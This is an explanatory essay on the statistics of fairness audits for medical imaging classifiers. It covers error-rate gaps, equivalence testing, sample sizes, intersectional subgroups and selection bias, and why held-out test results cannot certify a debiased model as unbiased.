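# Whether fairness audits on held-out test data can certify a debiased model as unbiased

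## What a fairness audit measures and what a certificate would claim

A classifier is a program that learns from past cases how to sort new ones, and hospitals now use classifiers to look for disease in medical images. A classifier can be accurate on average and still make more mistakes with one group of patients than with another. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which chest X-ray classifiers systematically underdiagnosed Black patients, which can delay their care. Developers respond by debiasing the model, which means training or adjusting it so that its errors differ less between groups. They then usually measure the remaining differences on data they set aside before training.

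A fairness audit, as the term is used here, measures only how a model's errors or scores differ between groups of people. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) call this a "disaggregated evaluation" because in other industries an audit is an official examination with agreed parties and duties. But "audit" remains the common term. Whether small differences justify calling a model unbiased depends on how much "unbiased" is supposed to cover.

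### A chest X-ray classifier and its data

A hypothetical classifier takes a chest X-ray and returns a score between 0 and 1 for one disease. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software flags the patient for a radiologist. The developers have one X-ray from each of 10,000 patients, 8,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B, and they split the patients at random into three sets. They train the model on 6,000 patients, the training set. They use another 2,000, the validation set, to decide when to stop training, which of several versions to keep, and where to put the threshold. The last 2,000 are the held-out test set, which nobody uses until the model is finished. The developers need this set because a model can memorise its training cases, so its success on them is poor evidence of how it will do on new ones.

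These proportions are common. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, surveyed 341 publications on debiasing and found that 60-20-20 was the most common split among those with a validation set. Real patients often have several X-rays, so developers have to split the data by patient. Otherwise, X-rays of the same person can end up in both the training and test data. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, split by patient when using 44,622 images of 15,000 patients from CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford.

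### Error rates, gaps and calibration

Suppose the test set contains 1,600 patients from group A and 400 from group B, and debiasing changed the results only for group B.

| | Group A | Group B before debiasing | Group B after debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 320 | 100 | 100 |
| – flagged (true positives, TP) | 272 | 70 | 84 |
| – missed (false negatives, FN) | 48 | 30 | 16 |
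| Patients without the disease | 1,280 | 300 | 300 |
| – flagged (false positives, FP) | 128 | 21 | 36 |
| – not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 1,152 | 279 | 264 |
| True positive rate | 85% | 70% | 84% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 7% | 12% |

The true positive rate (TPR), or sensitivity, is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, TP / (TP + FN). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the disease whom it flags, FP / (FP + TN). A fairness gap is the difference between two groups in a chosen measure. Here the TPR gap fell from 15 percentage points to 1 after debiasing, while overall accuracy barely changed, from 1,773 correct answers out of 2,000 to 1,772. Auditors count each group separately because overall accuracy can miss such a change.

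Equalized odds is the requirement that both rates be equal across groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced it as a condition on probabilities:

P(flag | group A, Y = y) = P(flag | group B, Y = y), for y = 1 (disease) and y = 0 (no disease).

Equal opportunity is a weaker requirement, under which only the line for y = 1 has to hold. Researchers turn equalized odds into a single number in several ways. One formula in the survey by Hort and colleagues adds the signed TPR and FPR differences. After debiasing, the TPR difference in the example (A minus B) is +1 point and the FPR difference is −2, so the sum is −1, which is smaller in size than the FPR gap alone. Reporting the two gaps separately avoids this cancellation.

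Calibration concerns the score and not the flag. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, illustrate it with 100 people who all receive a score of 0.6: if the model is calibrated, about 60 of them should turn out positive. For fairness this has to hold within each group. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* gives the corresponding gap at a score z; *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) defines it as

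δ(z) = E[Y | score = z, group 1] − E[Y | score = z, group 0].

If 60% of group A patients with a score of 0.6 have the disease but only 50% of group B patients do, the calibration gap at that score is 10 points, and a doctor would have to interpret the same score differently for each group. The table above can't show this gap because it contains flags but no scores. A model can pass on equalized odds and fail on calibration, so a claim that "the gap has closed" is incomplete without the measure used.

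### How developers debias a model

Some methods change the training data before training begins. With reweighting, developers weight each training case by its group and label, giving rare combinations more weight so that mistakes on them count more during training. Resampling does much the same by drawing some cases more often than others. In the example, the 6,000 training patients would include about 4,800 from group A and 1,200 from group B, so drawing each group B patient four times as often would represent both groups equally.

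Other methods change the training itself. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a penalty for wrong predictions, and a large group dominates an average. Worst-group optimisation, often abbreviated to group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group fares worst:

minimise over models θ: max over groups g of (average loss of θ on the training cases of g).

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tried this on classifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities. With standard settings, the model's accuracy on the worst group was 100% in the training data but 41.1% in the test data, and the test result was no better than with ordinary training. The benefit carried over to the test data once the researchers kept the model from fitting its training data perfectly, either by penalising large weights much more strongly (93.4%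 in training, 86.7% in testing) or by stopping training early (85.1% and 88.3%). Equal performance on training data is therefore weak evidence, and a held-out audit provides better evidence.

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) takes a different, adversarial approach during training. It trains a second network, the adversary, to guess a person's group from the classifier's output. To obtain equalized odds, the method also gives the adversary the true label, so the output helps it only if the output carries group information that the label doesn't. Each training step adjusts the classifier to lower the classifier's loss and raise the adversary's. If a strong enough adversary ends up guessing no better than it could from the label alone, equalized odds hold. On census data about income, the two groups' error rates came within about 1% of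 each other. Versions for X-rays often remove group information from the network's internal representation of the image instead of its output. Zhang and colleagues note in a footnote that "debias" may be the wrong word, since some bias can remain.

After training, developers can adjust the decision thresholds without changing the model. Hardt and colleagues show how to pick a separate threshold for each group so that error rates match. One fixed threshold per group is enough to equalise the TPR. Equalising the FPR as well may require deciding at random whether to flag patients whose scores fall between two cut-offs. Lowering the threshold for group B alone would flag more of its sick patients and more of its healthy ones, which is the kind of change shown in the table.

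### From frozen model to reported gap

The audit runs the same way whichever method the developers chose, because it uses only each test patient's group, recorded diagnosis and model output.

Before the audit starts, the developers choose one model, usually from many candidates. *MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark of debiasing methods for medical images, compares several rules for making this choice on the validation set, such as picking the model with the best overall performance or the best performance for the worst-off group. The choice of rule significantly affected the fairness results. The developers then freeze the model and set its threshold, again on validation data. Askari and Golnari used the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

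Next they run the frozen model on the test patients, save its outputs beside the recorded diagnoses, and count errors by group as in the table. They also have to decide which comparisons to make. Askari and Golnari compared every group with the largest one and, when averaging a group's miss rates over diseases, left out any disease with fewer than 20 positive records in that group. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) instead divides 34,809 test images into eight groups by combinations of sex, ethnicity and age. Which error is harmful depends on the label. X-ray datasets often include the label "No Finding", and for that label a false positive is an ill patient whom the model classifies as healthy, so the relevant rate is the FPR.

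Finally, auditors estimate the uncertainty in the gap, commonly with the bootstrap. They draw patients from the test set with replacement, recompute the gap, repeat this several hundred times (500 in Askari and Golnari), and report the range that contains most of the results.

Yang and colleagues provide an example of an audit in which debiasing succeeds. Their ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had miss rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 80–100 and those aged 18–40. Worst-group and adversarial methods closed this gap on test data from the same source, with similar overall performance. Abstracts sometimes claim more than this kind of result. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports the largest reduction in bias for one combination of methods on two X-ray datasets, and describes this as a path toward "equitable deep learning deployment in clinical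 radiology".

### What "unbiased" can mean

A certificate is a guarantee that a gap is below a given tolerance for a named population, measure and period. In the example, it might guarantee that the TPRs of groups A and B will differ by less than 5 percentage points among the patients a particular hospital X-rays next year. The audit result is much narrower, and inferring the guarantee from it requires several assumptions.

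The developers know for certain that the model flagged 85% of the 320 group A patients recorded as sick and 84% of the 100 in group B. This result depends only on correct counting and a correct record of who belongs to which group, and it remains true of those patients however the model performs on others.

The classifier is meant for new patients, though, so a useful certificate must cover more than the 2,000 in the test set. The most modest extension is to the distribution of similar patients from which these were randomly drawn. The developers must assume that the test patients are independent draws from that distribution and that nobody used them to tune the model. They also need enough patients to keep sampling error small. Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside and treat the probabilities as known. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) accounts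 for it by using held-out predictions to compute bounds on how far each group's performance departs from a target. In large samples, all the bounds hold at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

A bound of that kind is different from a failure to find a gap, although the terms used for the two overlap. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) bases its "fairness certification" on whether the confidence interval contains zero. For the TPR gap in the example, a 95% interval runs from roughly −7 to +9 points, so it contains zero. With a tolerance of 5 points, the model would pass that check but not earn a certificate, which requires the whole interval to lie within the tolerance. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) does start from a tolerance, but its formal test certifies a violation, rejecting only when there is strong evidence that the gap exceeds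 the limit. If the test does not reject, the gap may be small, or there may be too little data to detect a larger one.

So far, "sick" has meant "recorded as sick". *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026), for example, uses X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection, whose labels come from software that reads the radiologists' written reports, and counts every case that is not clearly positive as negative. To make claims about the true disease, the developers must assume that the recorded diagnoses are right in both groups, or at least that errors in them don't change the gap.

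The target population, meaning the people on whom the hospital will use the model, may differ from the people in the dataset. *MEDFAIR* separates in-distribution tests, where training and test data share one distribution, from out-of-distribution tests on data from elsewhere. A random split provides only the first kind of test. The TPR gap will carry over if sick patients in each group of the target population receive the same spread of scores as sick patients in that group of the test set. The FPR gap will carry over if the same is true of healthy patients. A change in how common the disease is does not by itself affect either rate. Calibration is harder to carry over, because a score of 0.6 corresponds to a different probability of disease when the disease is rarer.

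A claim about next year depends on all of this staying true, with the same model and thresholds. Barocas and colleagues similarly distinguish evaluating what happened to a specific set of people in the past from evaluating what may happen to those who encounter the system later. They note that the first is usually easier.

The broadest meaning of "unbiased" is that the model has no unfair effect on care. A flag helps a patient only through what staff do with it. Radiologists might overrule flags more often for group B, or follow-up scans might take longer to arrange. Barocas and colleagues point out that laboratory evaluation leaves out how people act on the output, and that testing the system where it is used can include this. To infer fair care from equal error rates, the developers would have to assume that staff respond to flags in the same way for both groups, that the same treatment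 follows, and that a missed diagnosis does equal harm in each.

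## What a finite test set can prove about a gap between groups

Even if the test patients are a random sample of the target population, their recorded diagnoses are correct, and nobody used their data to tune the model, the gap between groups in the test set will differ by chance from the gap in the population. The likely size of that difference depends mostly on the number of sick patients in the smaller group.

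### When an audit finds no significant gap

Take a test set with 1,000 sick patients in group A and 100 in group B, and a model that flags 85% of the sick in each. The measured TPR gap is zero. Its standard error, the typical distance between a measured gap and the true one, is

SE = √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.037.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about −7 to +7 points. Group B contributes ten elevenths of the variance of the estimated gap, so adding patients from group A would hardly help. Even an unlimited number would only narrow the interval from ±7.3 to ±7.0 points.

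A significance test checks only whether the data rule out a gap of exactly zero, so it can easily miss a large gap in a sample this small. If the true TPRs were 85% and 75%, an audit of this size would report no significant gap about four times in ten. If they were 85% and 80%, it would miss the gap more than three times in four. With enough data, however, even a trivial gap becomes significant, as *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) points out for audits of insurance prices. With 50,000 sick patients in each group, a model with TPRs of 85% and 84% would almost certainly fail the test. Developers who have to pass such a test are therefore better off with a small test set.

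Careful audits report a null result as a lack of evidence for a gap. *seeBias* (2025), which presents a tool for assessing fairness, evaluates a model that predicts whether a patient's heart will start beating again with resuscitation. In a cohort of 58,648 patients, the small TPR and FPR differences "did not provide strong evidence of racial disparities". That wording is accurate, but the result does not show that there are no disparities.

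### Equivalence testing

Equivalence testing shifts the burden of proof to the claim of equivalence. Huang and Hooker borrow it from drug regulation, where Schuirmann introduced it in 1987 to show that two products are equivalent in the body, not merely that nobody had detected a difference. It applies to the TPR gap, D = TPR(B) − TPR(A), as follows.

1. Before they see any results, the auditors fix the measure, the groups and a tolerance δ, here 5 points.
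2. They start from the assumption that the model is unfair, meaning that the true gap is at least δ in one direction or the other.
3. They run two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One rules out a deficit of δ or more for group B if (D + δ) / SE > 1.645. The other rules out an advantage of δ or more if (D − δ) / SE < −1.645.
4. The model passes only if both tests succeed.

The last step amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval, D ± 1.645 SE, lies entirely between −δ and +δ. A 90% interval is enough for a 5% error rate because an unfair model's true gap can lie beyond only one limit, and the model passes the test for that limit at most 5% of the time.

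In the example, the 90% interval runs from −6.2 to +6.2 points, so the model doesn't pass even though its measured gap is exactly zero. With 100 sick patients in group B, no result near these rates could have passed. Huang and Hooker use three verdicts: pass if the interval lies inside the tolerance band, fail if it lies entirely outside, and "insufficient information" otherwise. The model gets the third verdict, which doesn't count as a pass and should lead the auditors to collect more data.

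The tolerance has to be chosen on non-statistical grounds. Huang and Hooker take theirs from regulatory guidance, such as a price difference of 5% in a draft Colorado insurance rule, or the common requirement that one group's rate be at least 0.80 times the other's. If group A's TPR were 85%, that ratio would allow group B's to be as low as 68%. Developers of a diagnostic model would have to justify their own tolerance by the harm that extra missed diagnoses do.

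### How many patients a certificate needs

Developers who believe their model is fair will want a good chance of proving it, say 80%. If the true gap is zero, the measured gap can stray too far in either direction, so the 20% risk of failure splits into 10% on each side. A normal distribution has 10% of its area beyond 1.28 standard errors, which gives the condition

δ / SE ≥ 1.645 + 1.28.

With 1,000 sick patients in group A, a TPR of 85% and a tolerance of 5 points, group B needs 776 sick patients. The planning formula in Huang and Hooker accounts for only one of the two tests, so it uses 0.84 instead of 1.28 and gives 461 patients. With 461, the actual chance of passing is only about 60%.

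If 5% of group B's patients have the disease, the test set alone needs about 15,500 patients from group B to include 776 sick ones. Askari and Golnari had 15,000 patients from all groups for training and testing together. The table shows how the requirement changes with the tolerance and the true gap, assuming 1,000 sick patients in group A and 80% power.

| Tolerance | True gap | Sick patients needed in B | All patients in B at 5% prevalence |
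|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0 | 123 | about 2,500 |
| 5 points | 0 | 776 | about 15,500 |
| 4 points | 0 | 2,149 | about 43,000 |
| 3 points | 0 | out of reach | out of reach |
| 5 points | 2 points (85% and 83%) | about 7,800 | about 156,000 |

A tolerance of 3 points cannot be proved because the uncertainty in group A alone is too large. The last row is more realistic because debiasing rarely leaves a gap of exactly zero. Even when a model's gap is well within the tolerance, proving it can take ten times as many patients.

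The TPR depends only on sick patients, so auditors can draw the 776 they need at random from all of group B's confirmed cases instead of testing 15,500 people to find them. But if the disease is rare and the group is small, a single hospital may not have that many cases.

### Certification by empirical likelihood

The calculation so far works for a difference between two proportions. The method in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* covers almost any measure that is an average over cases. The auditors supply the held-out cases with their labels, the model's outputs, a list of groups, a score M for each case, a reference value θ and a significance level. The quantity of interest for each group G is

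ε(G) = E[M | G] − θ.

For the TPR gap, the cases are the sick patients, M is 1 for a flagged patient and 0 for a missed one, and θ is the TPR of group A.

The statistic measures how far one would have to distort the data to produce a supposed gap. At first each of the n cases carries the same weight, 1/n. The auditors choose a candidate gap ε and look for new weights p₁, …, pₙ that produce exactly this gap and otherwise stay as close to equal as possible. Formally, they maximise the product of all the n·pᵢ under two conditions:

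Σ pᵢ = 1, and Σ pᵢ (Mᵢ − θ − ε) = 0, where the second sum runs over the members of G.

The statistic ℓ(ε) is −2 times the logarithm of that maximum. It is zero if the candidate equals the measured gap and grows as the candidate moves away from it.

In the example, the model flagged 85 of group B's 100 sick patients. Reweighting these patients to give a TPR of 80%, a deficit of 5 points, raises each missed patient's weight within the group from 1/100 to 1/75 and lowers each flagged patient's to about 1/106. With θ treated as known, ℓ is then 1.68, and for a deficit of 10 points it is 5.95. The paper proves that in large samples ℓ at the true gap follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per group. For a single group, it exceeds 3.84 5% of the time, so the 95% interval contains every candidate gap with ℓ below 3.84, which here is −7.8 to +6.1 points. The interval is lopsided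 because 85% is closer to 100% than to 0%.

Zero lies inside the interval, so the model passes the paper's own check, but it would also have passed with 20 sick patients in group B. The same statistic can properly certify that the disparity is within set limits. The supplement contains a one-sided test whose null hypothesis is that the disparity is at or above a limit. Running that test at +5 points and its mirror image at −5 gives an equivalence test. Each part needs a value of ℓ above 2.71. In the example the two values are 2.45 and 1.68, so the data exclude neither limit.

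Whether an audit can establish a violation depends on the tolerance. The paper applies the method to real data from COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. Among 2,174 defendants whom COMPAS rated high-risk, a higher share of Black than white defendants reoffended, with a 90% interval for the difference of 2.2 to 5.5 points. In their follow-up on tolerances, Tang and colleagues certify a violation at a tolerance of 1 point but not at 3. The 3-point limit falls inside the interval, so at that tolerance the data establish neither a violation nor compliance.

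The guarantee holds only as the sample grows, and only under several conditions. The cases must be independent, so several X-rays of one patient can't count as separate cases. Each group must make up more than a negligible share of the data, and outcomes within it must vary. No group on the list may be redundant. If all the gaps were zero, for example, "everyone" would be redundant on a list that already included "men" and "women".

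Auditors usually have to estimate the reference value θ from the same test set. The original paper allows an estimate with ordinary sampling error, but the follow-up, by three of the same four authors, requires the error to be negligible compared with ordinary sampling error. An average over the same test set doesn't meet that stricter condition unless the reference group is far larger than the audited one. In the example the effect is small, because group A has ten times as many sick patients. If both groups had 100, a nominal 95% interval that treated θ as exact would be about ±7 points when it should be ±10, and it would contain the true gap only about 83% of the time.

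In the paper's simulations, with 2 to 10 groups and 2,000 to 8,000 cases, the nominal 95% regions contained the true disparities in 93.65% to 95.45% of repetitions, compared with 89.4% to 93.3% for the bootstrap method of Cherian and Candès. A faster closed-form variant took seconds instead of up to half an hour, but its coverage fell to about 91% with ten groups and 2,000 cases. Because the simulations used squared prediction errors and a known reference θ, they are good evidence for the chi-squared theory but weaker evidence for audits of missed diagnoses in small groups, where the reference is an estimate.

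### Many groups and many candidate models

Most audits compare more than two groups. If an audit makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and every true gap is zero, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Auditors can account for this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, or the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags.

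Both corrections protect the developers against false alarms. They also make the audit easier to pass if it counts the absence of an alarm as a pass. In the example, a Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons raises the chance of missing a true gap of 10 points from 39% to 78%.

Tang and colleagues simulate this trade-off with 26 groups of about 38 people each. When every group exceeded the tolerance by a fifth of a standard deviation, their strict test, combined with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, detected only 12% of the violations. A more sensitive screening test detected 46%. But when every group was exactly at the tolerance, the screening test wrongly flagged at least one group in 90% of audits, compared with 5% for the strict test. They therefore recommend using the screening test only for early warnings.

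Equivalence tests need no correction for multiple comparisons if auditors issue a certificate only when every group passes at the ordinary 5% level. If any group is outside the tolerance, a false certificate requires that group to pass its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, requiring every group to pass reduces power. If each of ten independent comparisons has an 80% chance of passing, all ten pass only 11% of the time. If auditors instead certify whichever groups pass, they need a correction. With ten independent comparisons and every group exactly at the tolerance, at least one group would receive a false certificate in 40% of audits.

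Testing many debiased versions of a model also raises the chance of a false pass. Suppose developers run the equivalence test on 20 versions, each with a true gap exactly at the tolerance. If the versions' errors were independent, at least one version would pass 64% of the time. Versions of one model make many of the same mistakes, so the actual probability is lower, but it is still above the 5% stated in the certificate.

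Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, criticise debiasing papers for tuning their methods to the distribution of the test set. They compared seven methods under a common protocol and found the results highly sensitive to the data used for tuning. Tuning on data that resemble the test set is a milder fault than tuning on the test set itself, because it doesn't exploit chance errors specific to the test patients. But it still gives the method information about future patients that developers may not have.

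The simplest remedy is to choose a model on the validation set and then use the test set once, on that model. If developers want to test 20 candidates, they can divide the 5% error rate among them, but in the example group B would then need about 5,800 sick patients instead of 776. Hospitals that repeat an audit over time face a similar problem. A certificate covers only the model the auditors tested.

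### Groups that the audit did not name

Even a large test set supports claims only about the groups compared. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example in which a classifier flags all Black men and all white women, and nobody else, in a population with equal numbers of Black and white men and women.

| Share flagged | Men | Women | Both sexes |
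|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Separate audits by race and by sex find no gap. If the disease is equally common in all four combinations of race and sex, the true positive rate and false positive rate are 50% for each race and each sex. Equalized odds therefore hold on both attributes, even though the model misses every sick Black woman.

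Milder versions occur in practice. In the Gender Shades study, described by Barocas and colleagues, three commercial programs that classify gender from photographs made more errors on women with darker skin than on women overall or on people with darker skin overall. Debiasing doesn't necessarily remove such gaps. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), Kearns and others found in later experiments that common fairness algorithms often satisfied their constraints on single attributes but substantially violated them on combinations of them.

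Broad categories hide differences in the same way. Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, used 418,000 visits to a Boston emergency department where patients could describe their race in detail. They divided four broad groups into 26 finer ones and trained models to predict three outcomes: admission to hospital, death or intensive care within 12 hours, and a return visit within 72 hours. For each outcome and broad group, they tested whether any finer group differed from the broad group as a whole, with a Bonferroni correction. At least one finer group differed in false positive rate in all 12 combinations of outcome and broad group, and at least one differed in the share of true cases the model missed in 8 of the 12.

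On one summary measure of accuracy, the models did significantly worse on all three outcomes for Brazilian patients than for white patients overall. The data contain 820 Brazilian patients and more than 117,000 who gave only "White", so the difference barely affects the broad average. For several outcomes and measures, performance varied more among the five groups within "Asian" than among the four broad groups. An audit limited to broad categories can miss the larger part of the variation.

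Auditing all the finer groups, though, requires the sample sizes above for each one. Movva and colleagues had 774 visits by Korean patients. At the average rate of 3%, about 23 would have led to a return visit, too few to certify any useful tolerance. Only about a fifth of all patients gave a more specific group.

The number of possible groups also grows quickly. With d yes-or-no attributes there are 2^d combinations, and more if groups may also depend on weighted sums of attributes. No model can be fair to every conceivable group, as Kearns and colleagues note, since any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. They therefore restrict the demand to a structured class of groups defined by protected attributes, and require for each group g in the class that

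share(g) × |FPR(g) − FPR(everyone)| ≤ γ,

where share(g) is the proportion of the population that belongs to g and is healthy. The sample needed to check all these groups at once grows with the complexity of the class and not with the number of groups. For the 2^d combinations it grows roughly in proportion to d.

This guarantee is weaker for small groups, such as patients with rare combinations of attributes, because the formula multiplies each group's deviation by its share of the population. With γ = 0.005, a group with a share of 20% may deviate by 2.5 percentage points, but one with a share of 1% may deviate by 50. Without some such weighting, no sample of reasonable size could cover all the groups.

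Finding a violating group can also be computationally hard. Kearns and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to learning to predict the classifier's decisions better than chance from the protected attributes alone. If the model flags some group unusually often, membership in that group helps to predict flags. Conversely, a rule that predicts flags well identifies a group with an unusual flag rate. The same holds for the FPR if one looks only at healthy people. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can solve this learning problem in every case, even for simple classes such as combinations of yes-or-no attributes. An efficient search may therefore find no violating group even when one exists.

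For most medical audits, this hardness result matters less than the shortage of patients. A computer can quickly check every combination of sex, five age bands and four ethnic groups. The hardness becomes a practical problem when there are many attributes, and even then ordinary learning methods often work. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search for unfairly treated groups across 18 protected attributes in a dataset on communities and crime, and trained classifiers that were approximately fair to all the groups their search could find.

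Auditors can also start from the errors instead of a list of groups, by finding patients on whom the model does badly and then describing who they are. *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (2026) compares two subgroups of 1,775 people each, one with high and one with low model performance. Non-Hispanic Black people made up 13.5% of the high-performance subgroup and 27.2% of the low-performance one. People in the low-performance subgroup were also poorer, had higher blood pressure and were less likely to have a college degree. The proportion of women was nearly the same in both, so an audit by sex alone would probably have missed most of this pattern.

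A search of this kind picks out the patients with the worst results, and some of those results are due to chance, so the gap it reports will tend to exaggerate the true one. Barocas and colleagues distinguish exploratory evaluations, in which auditors may look anywhere, from confirmatory ones, which test hypotheses stated in advance, and they regard most well-known evaluations as exploratory. Auditors can combine the two by searching one half of the test data and testing the groups they find on the other half, but each step then has only half the patients.

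## Why a random test split repeats the biases of the training data

The sample sizes above are enough only if the test patients are a random sample of the target population. But a random split makes them a random sample of the dataset, which contains only people who got an X-ray, received a recorded diagnosis and ended up in the archive. If that process left out some kinds of patients more than others, those kinds are underrepresented in both the training set and the test set.

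### What debiasing leaves unchanged

The usual debiasing methods don't fix this problem. Reweighting the data, changing the training or moving the thresholds doesn't change the test set or add patients whom the hospital never X-rayed.

The validation set comes from the same split, so thresholds set on it can be wrong for the same reason. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) gives an example with mammograms, in which researchers deliberately mislabelled images from the majority group. The TPR for that group was 0.898 when the validation labels were correct and 0.518 when they had the same kind of errors as the training labels.

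*Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) describes a "modeling-evaluating dualism" in which researchers cite biased data as the reason for building a fair model, then evaluate the model as if the data were unbiased.

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, prove a related result about methods that remove group information from a model's internal representation of an image. They call a method effective if it removes group information that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if the model loses nothing that helps to predict the test labels. No method can be both if training and test data follow the same distribution. Ideal ordinary training keeps group information only when it helps to predict the recorded diagnosis. That information helps just as much on a test set from the same distribution, so removing it makes predictions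 worse.

These methods therefore assume that the training data contain a bias that will be absent when the model is used, and a random split can't test that assumption. Jones and Glocker use the theorem to explain why benchmarks such as *MEDFAIR* found no consistent advantage over ordinary training. They also trained models on biased data and tested them on unbiased data. Removing group information helped the disadvantaged group when group membership was easy to detect in the images, as it is in chest X-rays, but both groups did worse when it was hard to detect.

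### Sick people who never get an X-ray

Selection bias occurs when the way people enter the data makes them differ from the target population. Suppose a model detects 95% of obvious cases of a disease and 60% of subtle ones in both group A and group B. Each group has 900 sick people, but more of the cases in group B are subtle. Every sick person in group A gets an X-ray. In group B, everyone with an obvious case gets one, but only 240 of the 540 people with subtle cases do, perhaps because doctors take mild symptoms less seriously in these patients.

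| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people | 900 | 900 |
| – with obvious disease | 540 | 360 |
| – with subtle disease | 360 | 540 |
| Sick people in the dataset | 900 | 600 |
| – with obvious disease | 540 | 360 |
| – with subtle disease | 360 | 240 |
| TPR in the dataset | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| TPR if everyone got an X-ray | 0.81 | 0.74 |

In the dataset, 60% of the sick patients in each group have obvious disease. The model detects 95% of obvious cases and 60% of the others, so its true positive rate (TPR) is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.81 for both groups. Among all the sick people in group B, only 40% have obvious disease, so the TPR is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.74. The audit finds no gap, but the target population has a gap of 7 percentage points.

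A larger test set would only narrow the confidence interval around zero. With enough patients, the model would pass an equivalence test with a tolerance of 1 point. Debiasing would not help either, because the training data show no gap to correct. If the developers reweight by group and diagnosis, every sick patient from group B gets the same weight, so the mix of obvious and subtle cases stays at 60 to 40.

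The 7-point gap appears if the hospital starts using the model on people it used to leave out, for example in a screening programme. If it keeps X-raying the same kinds of patients as before, those patients are the target population and 0.81 is correct for both groups. Care would still be unequal, because the hospital would find 729 of the 900 sick people in group A (81%) but only 486 of the 900 in group B (54%). An audit of the model would not detect this, because 300 of the sick people in group B have no X-ray. Some of them may appear in hospital records as healthy because nobody tested them, which is a problem with the labels.

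No one can detect the gap from the dataset alone. Suppose that 60% of group B's sick people had obvious disease, and that a third of them missed their X-ray by chance. The dataset would again contain 360 obvious and 240 subtle cases, but the TPR in the target population would be 0.81. No statistic computed from the dataset can distinguish these two situations. Jones and Glocker call the general problem "no fair lunch", meaning that opposing causal explanations can fit the same data equally well, so every debiasing method and fairness measure relies on assumptions about how the data arose.

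Missing patients can distort some measures and leave others accurate. If entry into the dataset depends only on group and diagnosis, each group's sick patients in the data are representative of all its sick people, and the same holds for the healthy. Each group's TPR and FPR then also apply to the target population, but its calibration generally doesn't.

If entry instead depends only on group and on what the image shows, people with the same image and group are equally likely to be sick inside and outside the dataset. A model that outputs exactly this probability therefore stays calibrated, but its TPR can still change, as it did in the example. If entry depends on both the image and the diagnosis, both calibration and TPR can change. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) derives the results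 on calibration from causal graphs. It concludes that comparisons between groups may be invalid under selection bias unless auditors state their assumptions about how the bias arose.

### Residual unfairness

Kallus and Zhou (2018) study what happens when developers equalise error rates on a dataset shaped by earlier decisions, in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*. For instance, a lender knows about repayment only for the applicants it approved, but will use its model on all applicants. Each person has observed features X, a group A and a true outcome Y. Z = 1 means past decisions put the person in the dataset, and T = 1 means the person belongs to the target population.

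The developers choose a threshold θ for each group so that the TPRs match in the dataset, as Hardt and colleagues proposed. Let F(θ) be the share of a group's true positives who score at or below θ, which is the group's miss rate. The effect of moving from the dataset to the target population is then

Δ(θ) = F(θ) in the dataset − F(θ) in the target population.

A group's TPR in the target population is its TPR in the dataset plus Δ. The adjustment made the dataset TPRs equal, so they cancel, and the gap that remains between groups a and b is

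TPR(a) − TPR(b) = Δ_a(θ_a) − Δ_b(θ_b).

In the X-ray example, group A's miss rate is 0.19 in both populations, so its Δ is 0. Group B's miss rate rises from 0.19 to 0.26, so its Δ is −0.07 and the remaining gap is 0.07. The identity also implies that even severe selection leaves no gap if it changes both groups' TPRs by the same amount.

Kallus and Zhou then ask which group will be disadvantaged. Suppose the lender approved applicants from group a with mediocre scores but demanded excellent ones from group b. They call this disparate benefit of the doubt. In the strong version, creditworthy people from group a score lower overall in the dataset than in the target population, while those from group b score higher. One of the two differences may be zero. No pair of thresholds that equalises the TPRs in the dataset can then favour group b in the target population, and at least one such pair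 puts it at a disadvantage. The X-ray example meets this condition if subtle cases score lower overall than obvious ones, because the data represent group A correctly but contain too many high scorers from group B.

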